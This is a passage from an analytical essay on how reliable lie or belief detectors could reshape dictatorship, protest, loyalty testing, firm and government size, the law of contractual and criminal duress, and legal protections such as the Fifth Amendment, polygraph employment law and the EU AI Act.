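Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry and becomes willing to join once 10% are protesting. She joins, bringing the total to 20%, so the third person joins, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. A small change in one person's willingness to protest has brought down the government, and nobody could have predicted it because everybody had been hiding their real opinions.

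A ruler with a detector could ask each of the ten what it would take to make them protest. He would find the second person as soon as she changed her mind and could arrest or promote her, so the protest would stop at one person. Keller similarly argues that a dictatorship can handle only so many rebels at once and so wants to catch people when they first have doubts.

But the citizens could use a detector too. Even before the second person's encounter, nine of the ten would be willing to protest if they knew that eight others would come. They stay home because they don't know this. If they could prove their willingness to one another, they could all go out on the same day without anyone having to change their mind. A detector would also help them expose a police informer at their meetings.

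The ruler would probably still have the advantage. He can question people one at a time in a police station, whereas the citizens have to find each other first and ask a dangerous question. If the police caught one member of the group, that person could not hide the others' names. One reader who replied to Keller thought detectors would make little difference because the real obstacle to revolution is communication, which governments can already suppress. If so, suppression would hinder the citizens' use of detectors but not the ruler's, because only the citizens' use depends on communication.

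### Rulers who tolerate mistakes

A ruler can also use a weak detector if he doesn't mind punishing innocent people. Suppose 50 of a ministry's 1,000 officials are secretly disloyal, and he dismisses everyone flagged by a detector with 75% accuracy. He loses about 38 disloyal officials and 238 loyal ones. The disloyal share of those who remain falls from 5% to under 2%. A court that cared about the innocent could not convict people on such evidence.

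This is a serious point in Keller's favour, because it means the harmful uses may arrive before the good ones. But the ruler would lose a quarter of his staff in a purge on this scale. The loyal officials he dismissed would have a new reason to hate him, and those who kept their jobs would have reason to fear the next test even if they had nothing to hide.

Some governments already want to measure loyalty. In 2022 a research institute in Hefei, China, announced a system that used facial expressions and brain waves to judge how receptive Communist Party members were to political education, and then deleted the announcement. The Common Reader's *Loyalty Tests* warns Americans against assuming that this could never happen in their country. In 2020 the White House personnel office interviewed officials from several departments about their career goals and their views on the administration's policies,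 supposedly to learn who would serve in a second term. Many of them privately called the interviews "loyalty tests". An official with private doubts could pass such an interview by saying the right things, but a detector would have forced him to admit his doubts, talk himself out of them or refuse to answer.

Loyalty tests might also damage the regimes that use them. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top while thinking the system was terrible in many ways, and then would not use violence to hold it together. A party that promoted people by a "loyalty index" could prevent someone like him from rising. Its leaders would really believe whatever the party required, even when it was false, and would choose their successors in the same way. Shulman worries that officials competing to look loyal could push such a system to extremes. The result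 might be a regime that was safe from reformers but bad at noticing its own mistakes.

### The case for testing the powerful and clearing the innocent

In an essay for Edge, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris considers deception perhaps the greatest obstacle to human cooperation, worse even than violence, because lies protect so many other wrongs, from fraud to genocide. He imagines detectors hidden behind the panelling of courtrooms and boardrooms. People would pass in and out of these "zones of obligatory candor" and find them as ordinary as having to wear clothes in a restaurant. The machines might stay expensive and rarely be switched on, but Harris thinks people would behave differently if they knew one was available whenever the stakes were high.

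The comparison with restaurants overlooks that somebody in a boardroom chooses the questions and sees the results. A rule about clothes treats everyone alike and gives the owner no information. Harris also expects well-intentioned people to be happy with the arrangement, but Schindler was well-intentioned and needed to lie. The rules of candour would have to exclude governments like the one he faced, and those governments would be the least likely to accept the exclusion.

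Harris is more persuasive about the courts. He expects detectors to make mistakes, but points out that societies already let judges and juries who are poor at telling who is lying decide whom to imprison. Milan notes that in *The Moral Landscape*, Harris predicts fewer wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. A near-perfect detector would let an innocent person with no alibi prove that he is telling the truth, which he has no good way of doing now. One of Keller's readers made a similar point, adding that mind reading would solve old crimes and stop some criminals from doing further harm.

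A mediocre detector might not bring the same benefit, although Harris suggests that anything that helps the courts even slightly will make them more just. Even a machine that is right more often than a jury would improve the jury's verdicts only if jurors gave its reading the right weight alongside the other evidence. In the experiment on accusations, people who bought a judgment from an algorithm with 67% accuracy accepted 85% of its accusations, which is far too trusting for a criminal trial.

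Another use would be to test people who hold or want power. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* suggests using accurate detectors only for random tests of government officials about illegal influences on their work. Bribes may total as much as a trillion dollars a year by some estimates, and corruption may do more harm by keeping honest businesses out of corrupt countries altogether.

A belief detector would be well suited to asking officials about bribes, because an official usually knows whether he has taken one. Some of Keller's readers would also test whether candidates have good intentions, but that would work less well, because a candidate may fully intend to govern honestly and still give in to temptation two years later. Voters would learn more by asking about past conduct every year.

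Other readers doubted that the powerful would ever submit to testing. A president could refuse by saying that the answers might reveal national secrets, and a chief executive could cite trade secrets. Either might agree to use only a machine set up by their own staff, who could make sure they passed. Civil servants and soldiers would have no such excuses. Supporters of a politician who failed might decide that the machine was wrong. One reader observed that voters already learn about plenty of bad conduct by powerful people and often do nothing, so a lack of information may not be the main problem.

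Reliable detectors might also help governments make agreements. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the podcast on which Shulman appeared, remarks that war is most likely when one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. If two leaders could prove that they meant to keep a treaty, both might be willing to disarm further. But a leader can pass such a test without knowing what their laboratories are doing, and a government that planned to cheat would have good reason not to tell its leader. The other side would also want to question the generals and scientists, and to repeat the tests after every election or coup.

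### Larger firms, larger governments

Friedman asks what would happen to the size of organisations if detectors were cheap and widely available. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a firm grows until doing one more thing itself would be more trouble than buying it from someone else. A carmaker that buys its brakes has to worry that the supplier is lying about their quality. If it makes them itself, it has to worry that its managers are telling their bosses what the bosses want to hear.

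A detector would reduce both problems. The carmaker would know whether the supplier believed in the brakes, and the directors would know whether the factory manager believed the schedule. Friedman concludes that firms might become larger or smaller, but society should become richer because reducing both problems lowers costs.

That seems right, but the gains might be very unequal. A firm that can tell when its workers are lying can also learn the lowest wage each would accept, and would take more of the surplus, as the seller of the piano did. It could also ask who was thinking of quitting or joining a union. The directors would still hear inaccurate forecasts from managers who had convinced themselves that all was well.

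Friedman finds the effect on governments harder to predict. If politics tends to produce governments of about the best size, the reasoning about firms also applies to governments, and the result is uncertain. If government size depends on how easily people can evade taxes, a detector would make governments bigger, because the tax office could ask each person whether they had declared all their income. If it depends on how easily politicians can lie to the public, a detector would make governments smaller.

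The second and third of these theories differ in who is questioned. Governments grow if officials can test taxpayers, and shrink if taxpayers can test politicians. Even if almost everyone has a detector, as Friedman assumes, either could happen, because the tax office can penalise people for not answering, while taxpayers usually cannot penalise politicians. A dictator also rarely knows how unpopular he is, because people who fear him tell him what he wants to hear. A detector could show him which grievances he must deal with to stay in power.

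### Compulsion, audits and access

Whether detectors would mostly serve rulers or the people they rule depends above all on who can be made to answer. Limiting the questions might be as important as limiting the tests. One of Keller's readers pointed out that asking how much a driver has drunk is very different from asking whether he is loyal to the leader. But a breathalyser can measure only alcohol, whereas a lie detector works on any question. A country that allowed questions about drinking would have to rely on its courts and police to prevent questions about loyalty.

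The protection also depends on what alternatives a person has if they refuse. An official who won't take a corruption test can find other work. A person who refuses a loyalty test in a country where the state is the main employer may not be able to, and the same would be true of any worker if every firm in the industry used the same test.

Audits become more important as detectors improve, because the owner of a trusted detector has more to gain by tampering with it than the owner of a bad one. Today, if a government announces that one of its critics has failed a lie test, many people will dismiss the result. If everybody knows that the detector is almost never wrong, a faked result could ruin the critic.

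Shulman discusses a closely related problem with AI systems that advise or defend a government. Rival parties will trust such a system only if people they trust have helped to build or check it. His example is US election supervisors, who must include members of both parties. Checking is difficult even for experts. Shulman doubts that Russia or China could find every hidden flaw in a program as large as Windows, and a rival state's lie detector could be just as hard to inspect.

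One remedy would be for each side to build its own detector and run both on the same interview. If the two machines disagreed, neither side would have to accept the result. A critic of a government could also ask for a second test on a machine the government didn't own. This would protect critics only in countries where independent machines were legal and they were free to use them.

One of Keller's readers thought mind reading was bound to arrive, and that the safest course was to develop it openly so that people could prepare and resist its use on a large scale. The alternative would be for one power to develop it in secret and quietly remove anyone it considered dangerous. Keller replies in effect that open development speeds up everyone's progress, because no company can keep its methods to itself, and that a few years' delay would be valuable. Even a short period of unequal access could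 have lasting effects, because a government that had a reliable detector five years before its citizens did could use it to find the people most likely to demand one of their own.

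## The law of duress: what a detector could prove

When someone claims that a threat made them sign a contract or commit a crime, a court has to work out, often years later, what the people involved believed and why they acted. A lie detector could help with that, but much of the law of duress doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

### Contracts signed under threat

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under section 175, a person can cancel a contract if the other side's improper threat induced them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. Section 176 lists the main kinds of improper threat, including threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation), threats of criminal prosecution, threats to sue made in bad faith, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under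 an existing contract with the victim.

English law has similar elements, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). The threat must be illegitimate, and it must have caused the victim to agree. If the pressure was economic, the victim must also have had no reasonable alternative.

The threat need not be the victim's only reason for signing. *Barton v Armstrong*, decided by the Privy Council in 1973, involved two major shareholders in an Australian company. Armstrong threatened to have Barton murdered, and Barton signed a deed worth $320,000 to Armstrong, partly to get him off the board. The trial judge believed Barton about the threats but found that his main reason for signing was commercial. The lower courts upheld the deed because Barton had not proved that he would have refused without the threats. The Privy Council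 held that a threat of violence need only be one of the reasons for signing, and that Armstrong had to show his threats had played no part. Economic pressure, by contrast, must be a significant cause.

A detector would have worked better with the Privy Council's rule than with the lower courts' rule. Barton could probably have said honestly whether the threats influenced him at all, but he might not have known what he would have done without them. If he didn't know, a detector could not have supplied the answer.

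According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), American contract law also protects unusually timid people, because the test of whether a threat induced the agreement is subjective. The court has to find out how the threat affected the particular victim, and a detector could check the victim's account.

### Crimes committed under threat

The criminal defence is much narrower. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018) sets out the English rules for prosecutors. The defendant must have feared death or serious injury to themselves, a close relative or someone else they were responsible for. They must have genuinely believed in the threat, with good reason. The defence also fails if a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the defendant's relevant characteristics, would not have given in. Age, sex, pregnancy and recognised mental illness can be relevant, but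 ordinary timidity is not. People who could have gone to the police, or who joined a violent gang, usually cannot use the defence, and nobody can use it for murder.

In the United States, the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962, has a similar standard. Under section 2.09, the defendant must have acted because of unlawful force, or a threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness in the same situation would have been unable to resist. The threat need not be of death or serious injury.

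The difference between genuine and reasonable belief mattered in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), a House of Lords case. Aytach Hasan admitted breaking into a house with a knife and trying to rob the safe. He said that a violent drug dealer, who had boasted of three recent murders, had threatened his family and sent another man to make sure he did it. The trial judge asked the jury whether Hasan had genuinely believed, "rightly or wrongly", that his family would be seriously harmed or killed. A good detector could have shown whether he believed this. But the House of Lords held that the belief must also be reasonable, which a detector cannot show.

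The threat doesn't have to be real, however. The Law Gazette's *Defence of duress* reports a 2003 appeal by people who hijacked an aeroplane from Afghanistan and said they were fleeing the Taliban. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant can rely on duress without proving that there was a threat, because believing in one is enough. Even if a detector proved that a gangster was bluffing, the person he frightened could therefore still rely on duress, provided they had good reason to believe him.

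Jurisdictions differ on who bears the burden of proof. In England, once there is some evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the US Supreme Court put the burden on the defendant for certain federal gun offences. Keshia Dixon bought guns while under indictment and lied on the forms. She said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she didn't. The court held that she had to show her story was more likely true than not. It relied mainly on the traditional rule and on what Congress would have expected, but it also mentioned the principle that a party with special knowledge of the facts should have to prove them. That principle would carry less weight if a machine could check what the defendant knew.

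The burden of proof also affects how accurate a detector has to be. A mediocre one could help defendants like Dixon, but English prosecutors would need a very good one. Suppose a jury has heard all the other evidence and thinks there is a 30% chance that Dixon's story is true. She then passes a test that is right 75% of the time about both liars and truthful people, and the jury hears the result. The chance rises to about 56%, enough for her to win. In England she would not have needed the test, since a 30% chance that she was telling the truth is already a reasonable doubt. If she failed it, the chance would fall to 12.5%, which should still be enough to acquit her. If she failed a test that was 99% accurate, it would fall to about 0.4%.

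English judges have kept the defence narrow partly because it is hard to disprove. In *Dao & Ors v R* (Court of Appeal, 2012), a woman found by police in a cannabis factory said she had been a prisoner there. She told the police that her captors had threatened her with a knife, and added at trial that they had threatened to kill her. But the police had found food, a small shrine and a key to the door. The court upheld her conviction on these facts, so it did not have to decide whether a threat of imprisonment alone could amount to duress. It was inclined to say no, partly because such a threat would be "all too easy" to assert.

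A near-perfect detector would answer this objection, and might allow a more generous defence. But the court also shared Lord Simon's 1975 worry that a broad defence could be a charter for "terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers", because a gang could give its members immunity by threatening them. A detector might make this worse. A gang leader could sincerely threaten each member before a robbery, and they could all truthfully say they had been afraid. The rule denying the defence to people who join violent gangs would then matter even more.

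### What a detector could and could not settle

A detector can help prove events as well as states of mind, because witnesses usually know what happened to them. Armstrong knew whether he had threatened Barton, and the woman in the factory knew whether anyone had threatened her. In many cases, helping to prove events would be the most useful thing a detector could do. A detector would help little when both sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was acceptable.

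| Question | Where it matters | Could a belief detector answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone make a threat? | Contract; in English criminal law, a reasonable belief in one is enough | Usually, by checking the account of someone who was there |
| Did the victim believe the threat? | Crime; contract, as part of causation | Yes |
| Was that belief reasonable? | Crime | No |
| Why did the victim give in? | Both | Partly, since people may not know all their reasons |
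| Was the threatener bluffing? | Rarely decisive in either | Yes, if the threatener answers |
| Did the threatener make the demand in bad faith? | Some contract cases | Yes, if the threatener had a definite belief |
| Was the threat improper? | Contract | No, except where this depends on bad faith |
| Was there a reasonable alternative? | Both | No |
| Would a person of reasonable firmness have given in? | Crime | No |

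The question about alternatives mostly concerns what the victim could have done, such as suing, borrowing money or finding another supplier, so an accountant's evidence would often help more than a detector's. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, doubt that courts should treat the lack of a reasonable alternative as essential. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to meet a deadline, and a supplier that demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as ruinous as missing the deadline, so refusing would be reasonable, but Kiener and Patterson think the supplier has still coerced the manufacturer. Under the usual test, the manufacturer might lose its claim because it could reasonably have refused.

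Cheap detectors might also change what counts as a reasonable alternative. American courts have rejected duress claims from people who could have gone to court or consulted a lawyer. A future court might ask why the victim had not tested whether the threatener was bluffing. That would be unfair to most victims, because the threatener could refuse the test and leave the victim no better informed. The question would be more reasonable if the threatener had offered to take the test.

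### A demand made in bad faith

The Times Travel case shows how a detector could settle a question of fact without settling who should win. Times Travel was a travel agent in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but flights on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline then flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. Many travel agents, including Times Travel, claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end Times Travel's contract and cut its fortnightly ticket allocation from 300 to 60, both of which the contract allowed. The airline then offered a new contract under which Times Travel would give up its claims. It had refused to let one of Times Travel's directors take a draft away for legal advice. Times Travel signed, and later asked the courts to cancel the agreement.

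The trial judge found that the airline had owed Times Travel its basic commission, a claim of more than £1.2 million, but had genuinely believed that it did not. The airline had no real defence to a smaller claim of £56,639, but the judge did not decide whether it had known this. He called the question of good or bad faith "moot" and found that neither side had proved its case.

All five Supreme Court judges ruled against Times Travel, but they disagreed about whether it should have won if the airline had known that it owed the money. Lord Burrows thought it would have won, because the airline would have made a "bad faith demand" after deliberately making the agent more vulnerable by cutting its supply of tickets. Lord Hodge, joined by the other three judges, thought Times Travel would still have lost. English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith and no rule against unequal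 bargaining power, so a monopolist may drive a very hard bargain.

In Lord Hodge's view, duress by lawful threats in business requires something more reprehensible. In one of his examples, shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China. They promised to find another ship and compensate the customers in full, so the customers did not look for a ship themselves. When it was too late for the customers to find one, the owners refused to provide the replacement unless the customers gave up their claims. The customers agreed under protest, and the court let them out of the agreement.

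A detector would be most useful under Lord Burrows's approach, where the outcome can depend on whether the airline believed it had a defence. Lord Hodge declined to go that far, partly because bad faith is difficult to prove. A good detector would weaken that reason but would not answer his main objection, which was that he could not see why demanding that someone give up a valid claim should be any worse, in principle, than demanding an exorbitant price for a new contract. Lord Burrows answered that courts have a clear standard for judging a dishonest demand about an existing right, but no such standard for judging the price of a new contract.

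Even a perfect detector might not find a clear belief to read. Lord Hodge pointed out that businesses often enter disputes without an informed idea of their rights, or on legal advice that they have a percentage chance of winning. A manager whose lawyer gives him a 40% chance can honestly say he thinks the company may have a defence. A manager who avoids asking a lawyer can honestly say the same, and avoiding legal advice might become common if courts used detectors. In a large company, the accountant who knows about the debt may never speak to the manager who makes the demand.

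The timing of the test also matters. A detector used at trial can only check what a witness now believes about what he believed years earlier, and people often come to believe their own side of a dispute. In another case the Supreme Court discussed, a supplier demanded £17,000 for stolen cigarettes in the honest but mistaken belief that its customer owed the money. By the time of the appeal, the supplier knew of its mistake but still had not repaid the customer. A test at that point would have shown that it no longer believed in its claim, but the court was concerned with what it had believed when it made the demand. Testing the supplier during the original dispute would have given much better evidence of that belief.

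English blackmail law already depends on what the threatener actually believes. Under the Theft Act 1968, a demand backed by menaces is not blackmail if the person making it believes there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. A perfect detector could therefore clear someone with very strange ideas about what is proper. In 2018 a judge suggested a similar test for contract law, but based on what reasonable and honest people would think. Lord Burrows rejected this as too uncertain for business and preferred to ask what the threatener actually believed. If detectors made such beliefs easy to prove, more judges might come to agree with him, though this could reward people for having low standards.

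### Whether a threatened person still chooses

Courts have often explained duress as an "overborne will", meaning that the contract fails because the victim lost their free will and did not really choose to sign it. Kiener and Patterson reject this explanation because someone at gunpoint still weighs the options and makes a deliberate choice. They quote the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote in 1982 that "duress is not inconsistent with act and will". The US Supreme Court took a similar view of Dixon. Even if the threats had overborne her will, she still knew that she was lying on the forms. Duress might excuse her conduct, but she still had the state of mind the offence required.

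The main alternative is to ask whether the threatener wrongly forced the victim to choose between bad options. Kiener and Patterson use two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In the first, a man tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless he is let into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which will cost the club $1,000. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that will cost the club the same amount. The owner is under the same pressure in both cases and gives in for the same reason. But Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid in the first case and not the second, because the man threatens to do something wrong only in the second. A detector that checked the owner's account of his own feelings would not distinguish between the two cases.

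The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that coercion requires both a wrongful threat and a victim who is entitled to give in to it. He also explained why desperate circumstances alone do not invalidate consent. A cancer patient may have no acceptable alternative to surgery, but would be worse off if nobody could accept their consent. Two judges in *Barton v Armstrong* similarly wrote in dissent that a lack of choice negates consent in law only when the pressure is of a kind the law regards as illegitimate.

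This account fits the cases better, but it has to explain why it is sometimes wrong to threaten something lawful. Anyone may lawfully report a forger to the police, but English courts have refused to uphold agreements in which a forger's relatives took on his debts to save him from prosecution. The legal scholar Peter Birks thought that if lawful threats could count as duress, judges would have to appeal to social morality to decide which ones were acceptable. Kiener and Patterson propose that a person who obtains consent by certain kinds of wrongdoing disqualifies himself from claiming any rights under it. That explains well why only the victim can cancel the contract, but judges would still have to decide which conduct is bad enough to disqualify someone.

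A detector would be more useful under a test proposed by the law professor Einer Elhauge. He argues that a threat is coercive if it is "contrived", meaning that the threatener would not have carried out the threatened act if he couldn't have used it as a threat. This resembles Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings. One could ask the airline's managers whether they would have dropped Times Travel even with no hope of getting it to give up its claims. They probably wanted someone to sell their tickets, and one witness accepted that the purpose of the notice was to make agents lose their claims. Times Travel might therefore have won under Elhauge's test, although it lost under the existing law.

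The dispute affects how much authority a detector should have. If duress were a loss of will, a detector that could check whether people felt able to refuse would nearly settle the case. But if duress depends on what the threatener was entitled to do, a judge must still decide whether the threat was wrong, even after a detector has established some of the facts.

### Meaning a promise made under threat

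A coerced person can be sincere. Barton may have fully intended to honour the deed when he signed it, since his fear of being murdered gave him a strong reason to comply. Schelling's kidnap victim, while still tied up, can likewise sincerely promise to stay silent. If a detector passes such a promise, it shows that the speaker intends to keep it, but not whether he gave it freely.

It would be better to ask signers about threats than to ask whether they are signing of their own free will. Someone at gunpoint who agreed with Atiyah could truthfully say yes to the question about free will, because he had considered the alternatives and chosen to sign. The directors of Times Travel would probably have truthfully said no, though the courts held the company to its contract. The better questions are whether anyone threatened the signer, what the threat was, and whether it was one of the reasons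 for signing.

A bank could put such questions privately to an elderly customer before a large transfer. This might be one of the best uses of a detector, because it would reveal a threat before the money was gone. If the answers did reveal a threat, the customer would need protection, especially if the person who made it was waiting outside. The bank would also have to keep the questions narrow, or it would learn much more about its customers than it needed to.

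Under existing law, a victim of duress can cancel a contract even if they sincerely agreed to it. They may lose this right by accepting the contract after the pressure has ended. In one Canadian case, a manager made an employee who feared for his job sign an agreement to pay off a client's debt. The court would have treated this as economic duress, but the employee lost because of how he behaved afterwards. A detector could help by testing whether someone is sincere when they say, once they are safe, that they still accept the contract. A sincere statement made then is much better evidence of free consent than anything they said during the threat. The tester would first have to make sure that they no longer felt threatened.

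If a detector can show that promises made under threat are sincere, it is harder to decide whether the law should change. Suppose a kidnapper would release his captive today in return for a promise of $10,000 next month, but only if a court would enforce it. The captive might badly want to be able to make a binding promise. Wertheimer would uphold contracts made in desperate circumstances because people in trouble need to be able to help themselves, and that reason seems to apply to the captive too.

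Enforcing the promise, however, would also help the kidnapper, and kidnappers would soon know it. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings a year and 10 of the victims die. If enforcing their promises halved the risk to each victim but tripled the number of kidnappings, 15 people would die instead of 10. These invented numbers show how a rule that every captive would want could be bad for people in general. Wertheimer's argument concerns misfortunes such as cancer, which do not become more common when patients can consent to treatment. Kiener and Patterson would add that the kidnapper has lost any standing to demand the money, whatever the effect on other kidnappers.

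A detector would strengthen the case for refusing to enforce promises made to a kidnapper. At present a kidnapper has little reason to accept a promise of later payment, so it matters less whether a court would enforce it. If a detector showed him that his captive meant the promise, his main remaining risk would be that the captive changed his mind after being released. The law can preserve that risk by refusing to enforce the promise. A promise not to report the kidnapping would have a further problem, because the House of Lords held in 1866 that an agreement to stifle a prosecution was illegal.

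### "Take the test or lose the deal"

Whether demanding a lie test could itself be duress has to be argued by analogy, because none of the cases above involved such a demand.

If a seller tells a buyer to take the test or find another house, the buyer probably has no claim, because people are generally free to refuse a deal for any reason or none. Courts have allowed much harsher demands. In a New Zealand case that the Supreme Court discussed, the three owners of a tourism company received an unexpectedly high offer of AUD 112 million. One, who held only 6.2% of the shares, refused to sell unless each of the other two paid him an extra AUD 2 million. They paid, and one of them later sued, but the New Zealand court held that the minority owner was entitled to act in his own interest.

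The buyer would have a stronger claim if the two sides already had a contract. Suppose a builder halfway through a house says he will stop work unless the customer takes a test about how much more she could afford. That is a threat to break his contract, the most common kind of economic duress in English law. If she has no other way to get the house finished in time, and the test leads her to agree to a higher price, she should be able to cancel the increase. A New York court found duress in a well-known case where a supplier got higher prices by threatening to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract.

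The shipping case suggests another way the demand could be improper. A seller might promise not to ask for a test, wait until the buyer has turned down every other house, and then insist on a test. If the promise was a deliberate trick to leave him with no choice, her conduct would look much like the shipowners'. The analogy is imperfect because the shipowners had also broken a contract and were trying to escape a claim for it. A threat to report someone to the police unless they take the test would be easier to challenge, at least if the person making it wanted the answers for private gain.

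A worker would find it harder to claim duress if every employer in her industry demanded a test. She might have no reasonable alternative, but existing law also requires an improper threat. English judges have repeatedly left the control of monopolies and unequal bargaining power to Parliament. A statute could help her by restricting such tests, as US federal law already restricts polygraphs in most private employment. If an employer could not lawfully dismiss a worker for refusing a test, a court could much more easily find a threat to do so improper.

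Even a successful claim might not help the customer much. A court can cancel the higher price the builder obtained, but he would still know how much she could afford the next time they negotiated, and he could tell other builders. To protect her properly, a court would have to stop him from demanding the test or make him pay for what he had learned.

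## The law on being made to reveal one's mind

Several laws help people keep their thoughts from a lie detector. Some exist mainly because detectors make mistakes, and a reliable detector would remove that reason. Others exist to limit the power of employers and the police, or to protect a person's thoughts as their own, and those reasons would still apply.

### Lie tests in court

In 1992 Edward Scheffer, an American airman working as a drug informant, gave a urine sample and then took a polygraph test. The Air Force examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he must have taken the drug unknowingly and asked to use the polygraph result as support. The judge refused to allow it because Rule 707 of the military rules of evidence forbids any mention of a polygraph, and the court convicted him.

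In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court upheld the rule. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the dispute over the polygraph's reliability was enough to justify a ban. Some studies had put its accuracy at around 87%, while critics thought it little better than a coin toss.

Justice Thomas gave two further reasons, which only three other justices accepted. He argued that disputes about the test would distract from the trial, and that judging witnesses is the jury's job, or as an earlier court had put it, "the jury is the lie detector". He worried that jurors would defer to an expert who seemed infallible. Justice Kennedy and three colleagues thought this second argument demeaned jurors. Justice Stevens, who would have struck down the rule, agreed with them on this point.

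A reliable detector would therefore remove the only reason for the ban that a majority supported. It would also weaken Thomas's worry about jurors, since they would usually be right to trust a near-perfect machine. The view that people should be judged by other people would remain, and some may hold it strongly, but five justices did not think it could justify the ban.

The decision permits a ban on lie tests in court but does not require one, so lawmakers could still try to keep them out. Kennedy doubted that a total ban was wise and said a later case might present a stronger case for admitting the evidence. In 1998, New Mexico already admitted polygraph evidence fairly freely, although most states did not.

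Stevens argued that a polygraph result in a defendant's favor deserves more trust than one against him, because the test fails innocent people more often than it passes guilty ones. Suppose the test catches 90% of liars but clears only 70% of honest people, and half of those tested are lying. About 88% of the people who pass are honest, while only 75% of those who fail are lying. A court might then admit only the tests that defendants passed. But a guilty defendant could take the test privately three times and report only a pass. If he had an independent 10% chance of passing each time, he would have a 27% chance of passing at least once. Scheffer took his test with a government examiner, so this objection did not apply to him.

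### The right to silence

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that nobody can be forced to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), police arrested a man for drunk driving while he was in hospital after a crash. A doctor took his blood on a police officer's instructions, although the man objected. The US Supreme Court allowed the test result as evidence because this protection covers only "testimonial or communicative" evidence, such as answers to questions, and not physical evidence, such as blood or fingerprints.

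A lie detector does not fit neatly on either side of this line. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, noted that a polygraph measures the body but may be a way of getting testimony. He wrote that forcing someone to take a test that judges guilt from bodily responses would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". The case was about blood, so the remark did not decide anything, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants protection from a good detector because it does not depend on the test being inaccurate.

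The privilege against self-incrimination has gaps. If a suspect chooses to talk and the police later run the recording through a detector, they have not forced him to say anything. They might also argue that strain in a voice is physical evidence, which the privilege does not cover. In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), the Supreme Court treated a drunk driver's slurred speech as physical, but his failure to work out the date of his sixth birthday as testimonial. Using strain to find out what a speaker believed seems much closer to the birthday question than to using slurred speech to show that he had been drinking, but a court could disagree.

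Farahany's *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012) proposed replacing the two categories with four. Evidence can identify someone, as a fingerprint does. It can arise automatically, without conscious thought. It can be a record, such as a photograph or a memory, or an utterance, silent or aloud. The four categories describe brain scans better than the old two do. If a suspect's brain responds to a picture of the murder weapon, the response may be automatic, but it reveals a memory. A lie detector would combine an uttered answer with automatic signs of whether the speaker believed it, so courts would still have to decide which mattered more.

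Courts already have trouble with simpler cases. In CAFE's *The Thumb, the Thought, and the Fifth*, Farahany compares two decisions about suspects whose thumbprints unlocked their phones. In one, officers pressed the suspect's thumb to his phone, and the court held that this was not testimonial. In the other, officers ordered the suspect to unlock his phone, and the court held that unlocking it was testimonial, partly because it revealed that he controlled the phone. If such a small difference matters for a thumbprint, how the police collect a brain signal or a voice recording could matter just as much.

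How well the privilege would survive also depends on why it exists. *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control* (2010) discusses two common justifications. One is that the privilege protects innocent suspects whose statements might be unreliable. A near-perfect detector would weaken this justification because it could expose a false confession. The other is that the privilege spares guilty people a cruel choice between incriminating themselves, lying under oath and being punished for refusing to answer. A detector would make that choice worse, since lying would no longer work.

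Fox (2009), in *The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control*, offers a different justification, that the state should not take over a person's thoughts to convict them. This would apply even to a painless and perfectly accurate test, and it explains why many people would object to such a test even if they were sure it would never convict anyone innocent.

Even the strongest version of the privilege covers only self-incrimination. American prosecutors can force a witness to testify by guaranteeing that they will not use the testimony, or anything it leads them to, against that witness. At present, such a witness may get away with falsely claiming to have forgotten. With a detector, prosecutors could expose that lie and force a reluctant gang member to inform on all the others.

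### Lie tests at work

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 gives most workers more protection from lie tests than the Constitution does. It generally bars private employers from asking a worker or applicant to take a lie test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone for refusing. The law covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar mechanical or electrical devices used to judge honesty. It is less clear whether it covers software that only analyses a transcript.

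In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which a job applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview for the pharmacy chain CVS broke a Massachusetts law on lie detectors.

The federal law has large exemptions. It does not apply to government employers, so it did not protect the members of the Joint Staff whom the Pentagon tested over leaks. Some security firms and drug companies can give polygraphs to certain applicants. Other private employers can test a worker while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if they reasonably suspect the worker and the worker had access to the missing property.

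The unreliability of polygraphs was an important argument for the law. A 1983 review for Congress, which the US Supreme Court mentions in Scheffer's case, had found that polygraphs used in criminal investigations did better than chance but made a significant number of errors. But the law makes no exception for accurate machines, so a reliable detector would also be illegal until Congress changed the law, which employers would probably press it to do.

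The case for keeping the law would then rest on what employers might ask. A shop has a good reason to ask a cashier whether she stole from the till, but a much worse one to ask her the lowest wage she would accept. A more accurate detector would make the wage question more harmful to her.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

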